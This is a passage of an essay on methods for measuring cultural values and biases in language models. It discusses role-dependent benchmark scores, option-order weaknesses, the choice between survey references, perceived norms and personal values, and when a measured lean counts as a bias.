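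The models' ranking was more consistent than chance would produce in every comparison. It barely changed between English and Russian or between temperatures, but it changed much more between roles, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 for emancipative values and 0.35 for secular ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, but a model called T-Lite moved from 19th place to 4th. The test can therefore identify the models at the extremes but not rank those in the middle.

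Didenko and colleagues' scores varied a great deal with the model's role and the scenario's theme. Models chose the emancipative or secular option 80 percent of the time when judging another person, 67 percent when advising and 57 percent when acting as an agent. They also chose it more often in family scenarios (76 percent) than in work scenarios (58 percent), which resembles the contrast between marriage and work in the advice audit. The researchers explicitly reject the idea that the scores are invariant across these conditions. A figure for how emancipative a model is therefore means little unless readers also know the mix of roles and themes used to measure it.

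The fixed order of GYROval's options is a serious weakness. Among the 141 scenarios in which an automatic check could identify the emancipative or secular option, that option came second in 129, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look progressive. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they no longer have its details. They also have no human answers to the scenarios. They used a single answer format partly because another project, STONIC, had found almost no relation between models' questionnaire answers and their free-text replies to situations (a median rank correlation of 0.04). GYROval's scores may therefore not predict free text either.

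### Whose values should the reference be?

Most studies compare a model with a national average, which may describe nobody. If half of a country answers 1 and the other half answers 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but agrees with no one. Matching the most common answer is not much better. *Whose Norms?* (2026) warns that models such as Qwen and Mistral may choose the majority's answer and still miss how people weigh their own preferences against their culture's expectations.

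Researchers can compare the whole spread of answers instead. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) adds ten models to a country's survey respondents and checks whether the models agree with one another more than the residents do. If so, the models exaggerate the country's consensus. But it isn't clear that advice should match the residents' spread. If 30 percent of people in a country would tell the applicant to stay, a chatbot shouldn't necessarily tell a random 30 percent of applicants to stay.

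In Re³Culture, the dataset that Yao and colleagues built from their four-country study, values differed almost as much between demographic groups within a country (0.306 on average) as between countries (0.354). With roughly 150 to 200 people per country, the groups are small, so chance exaggerates the differences between their averages. But groups chosen by age, sex, region or ethnicity also differed from the whole sample more than random subsets did, so chance isn't the full explanation. A reference based mostly on young city-dwellers could be nearly as misleading as one from a neighbouring country.

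Yao and colleagues also asked each person both what they personally consider right and what they believe their community expects. The answers were similar but not the same. The difference could change how researchers classify a model's advice to the applicant. Suppose most Korean parents would privately let a grown child go abroad but believe that other parents would object. A model that recommends going would match the parents' personal values but contradict the norm they perceive, so whether its reply counted as Korean would depend on which question the researchers had asked.

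Perceived norms are better for predicting how relatives and neighbours will react, while personal values are better for judging whether users would agree with a reply. Perceived norms can also exaggerate the most visible customs, repeat stereotypes and lag behind changes in what people want. The World Values Survey mostly asks respondents for their own views. GLOBE's scores for how a society is and how it ought to be are not interchangeable either.

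Simulating the human reference with a model makes the problem worse. For nearly every culture, the simulated answers were closer to perceived norms than to personal values, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. They also varied less than people's answers. This is another reason to doubt comparisons between a model's unmarked text and its own "Indian" text.

### When is a lean a bias?

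Researchers often report a measured difference as a bias, and a bias as something to fix. Each step needs a further premise. For example, 91 percent of the films that Gemma 3 12B recommended to users who gave no details were Western, but that figure alone doesn't establish that the recommendations were biased or that they should change.

| Claim | Premise it needs | What it would take for the films |
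|---|---|---|
| The text differs from the reference | The gap is larger than wording and chance produce, and both sides did the same task | Lists that people compiled for an unknown viewer |
| The model leans towards one culture | The text is closer to that culture than to others, on a scale that works for all of them | Lists from several countries, sorted by the same rules |
| The model is biased | The text ought to match the reference | A reason to prefer world film production, world audiences or the service's own users as the standard |
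| The model should change | The change would do more good than harm, and whoever makes it has the right to decide | Evidence that users want or benefit from a different list |

The first two claims are empirical. The third depends on a judgement about what the text should be like, which more data can't provide. Naous and colleagues relied on such a judgement when they described an even split between Arab and Western items as a Western default. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) advises researchers to state separately which behaviour they are modelling and which normative concept they are applying to it, and not to call general preferences "human values" without arguing for the stronger term.

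The fourth claim doesn't follow from the third. A model could be biased by a fair standard and still be better left alone if the only available correction replaced its default with stereotypes. A model that matches a population exactly might still need correcting, because it can reproduce that population's prejudices. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* suggests layering the standards, with a minimum that applies everywhere, local norms within it and individual preferences within those. This leaves open who sets the minimum and whether local norms should mean the majority's norms, which is disputed for advice in particular.

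### What a sound study would report

A study of cultural defaults should begin with unmarked prompts and reverse half of its dilemmas so that siding with the user doesn't always count as individualism. It should put the same conflict into several genres, such as advice, a story and a newspaper column, and report each separately. With 40 dilemmas, three genres, five wordings and 20 samples of each combination, a model would write 12,000 texts, which is affordable. Libovický recommends dozens of samples and more than one measure of distance. Using several wordings and genres also makes it possible to calculate persistence.

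Nguyen and Ahmad recommend choosing the prompts in advance, testing at least one alternative and publishing a margin of error with every position on a map. They would also exclude questions with a noise-to-signal ratio above 1. That is sensible for ranking models, but a study of a lean that all models share should keep those questions, because agreement among the models can by itself make the ratio high.

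The human baseline is the expensive part, because people in each country would have to write from the same prompts. The researchers would report differences within countries as well as between them. Each writer could also state what they personally think and what they believe others expect.

Judges from the cultures concerned should score a sample of the texts without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. An LLM judge could then score the rest if it agrees with the human judges in each language. *Consensus Is Not Enough* argues that a single score hides disagreement that may be part of what a cultural study is meant to measure. If Indian judges split evenly on whether a reply respects the applicant's parents, the study should report the split, because an average would suggest that every judge found the reply moderately respectful.
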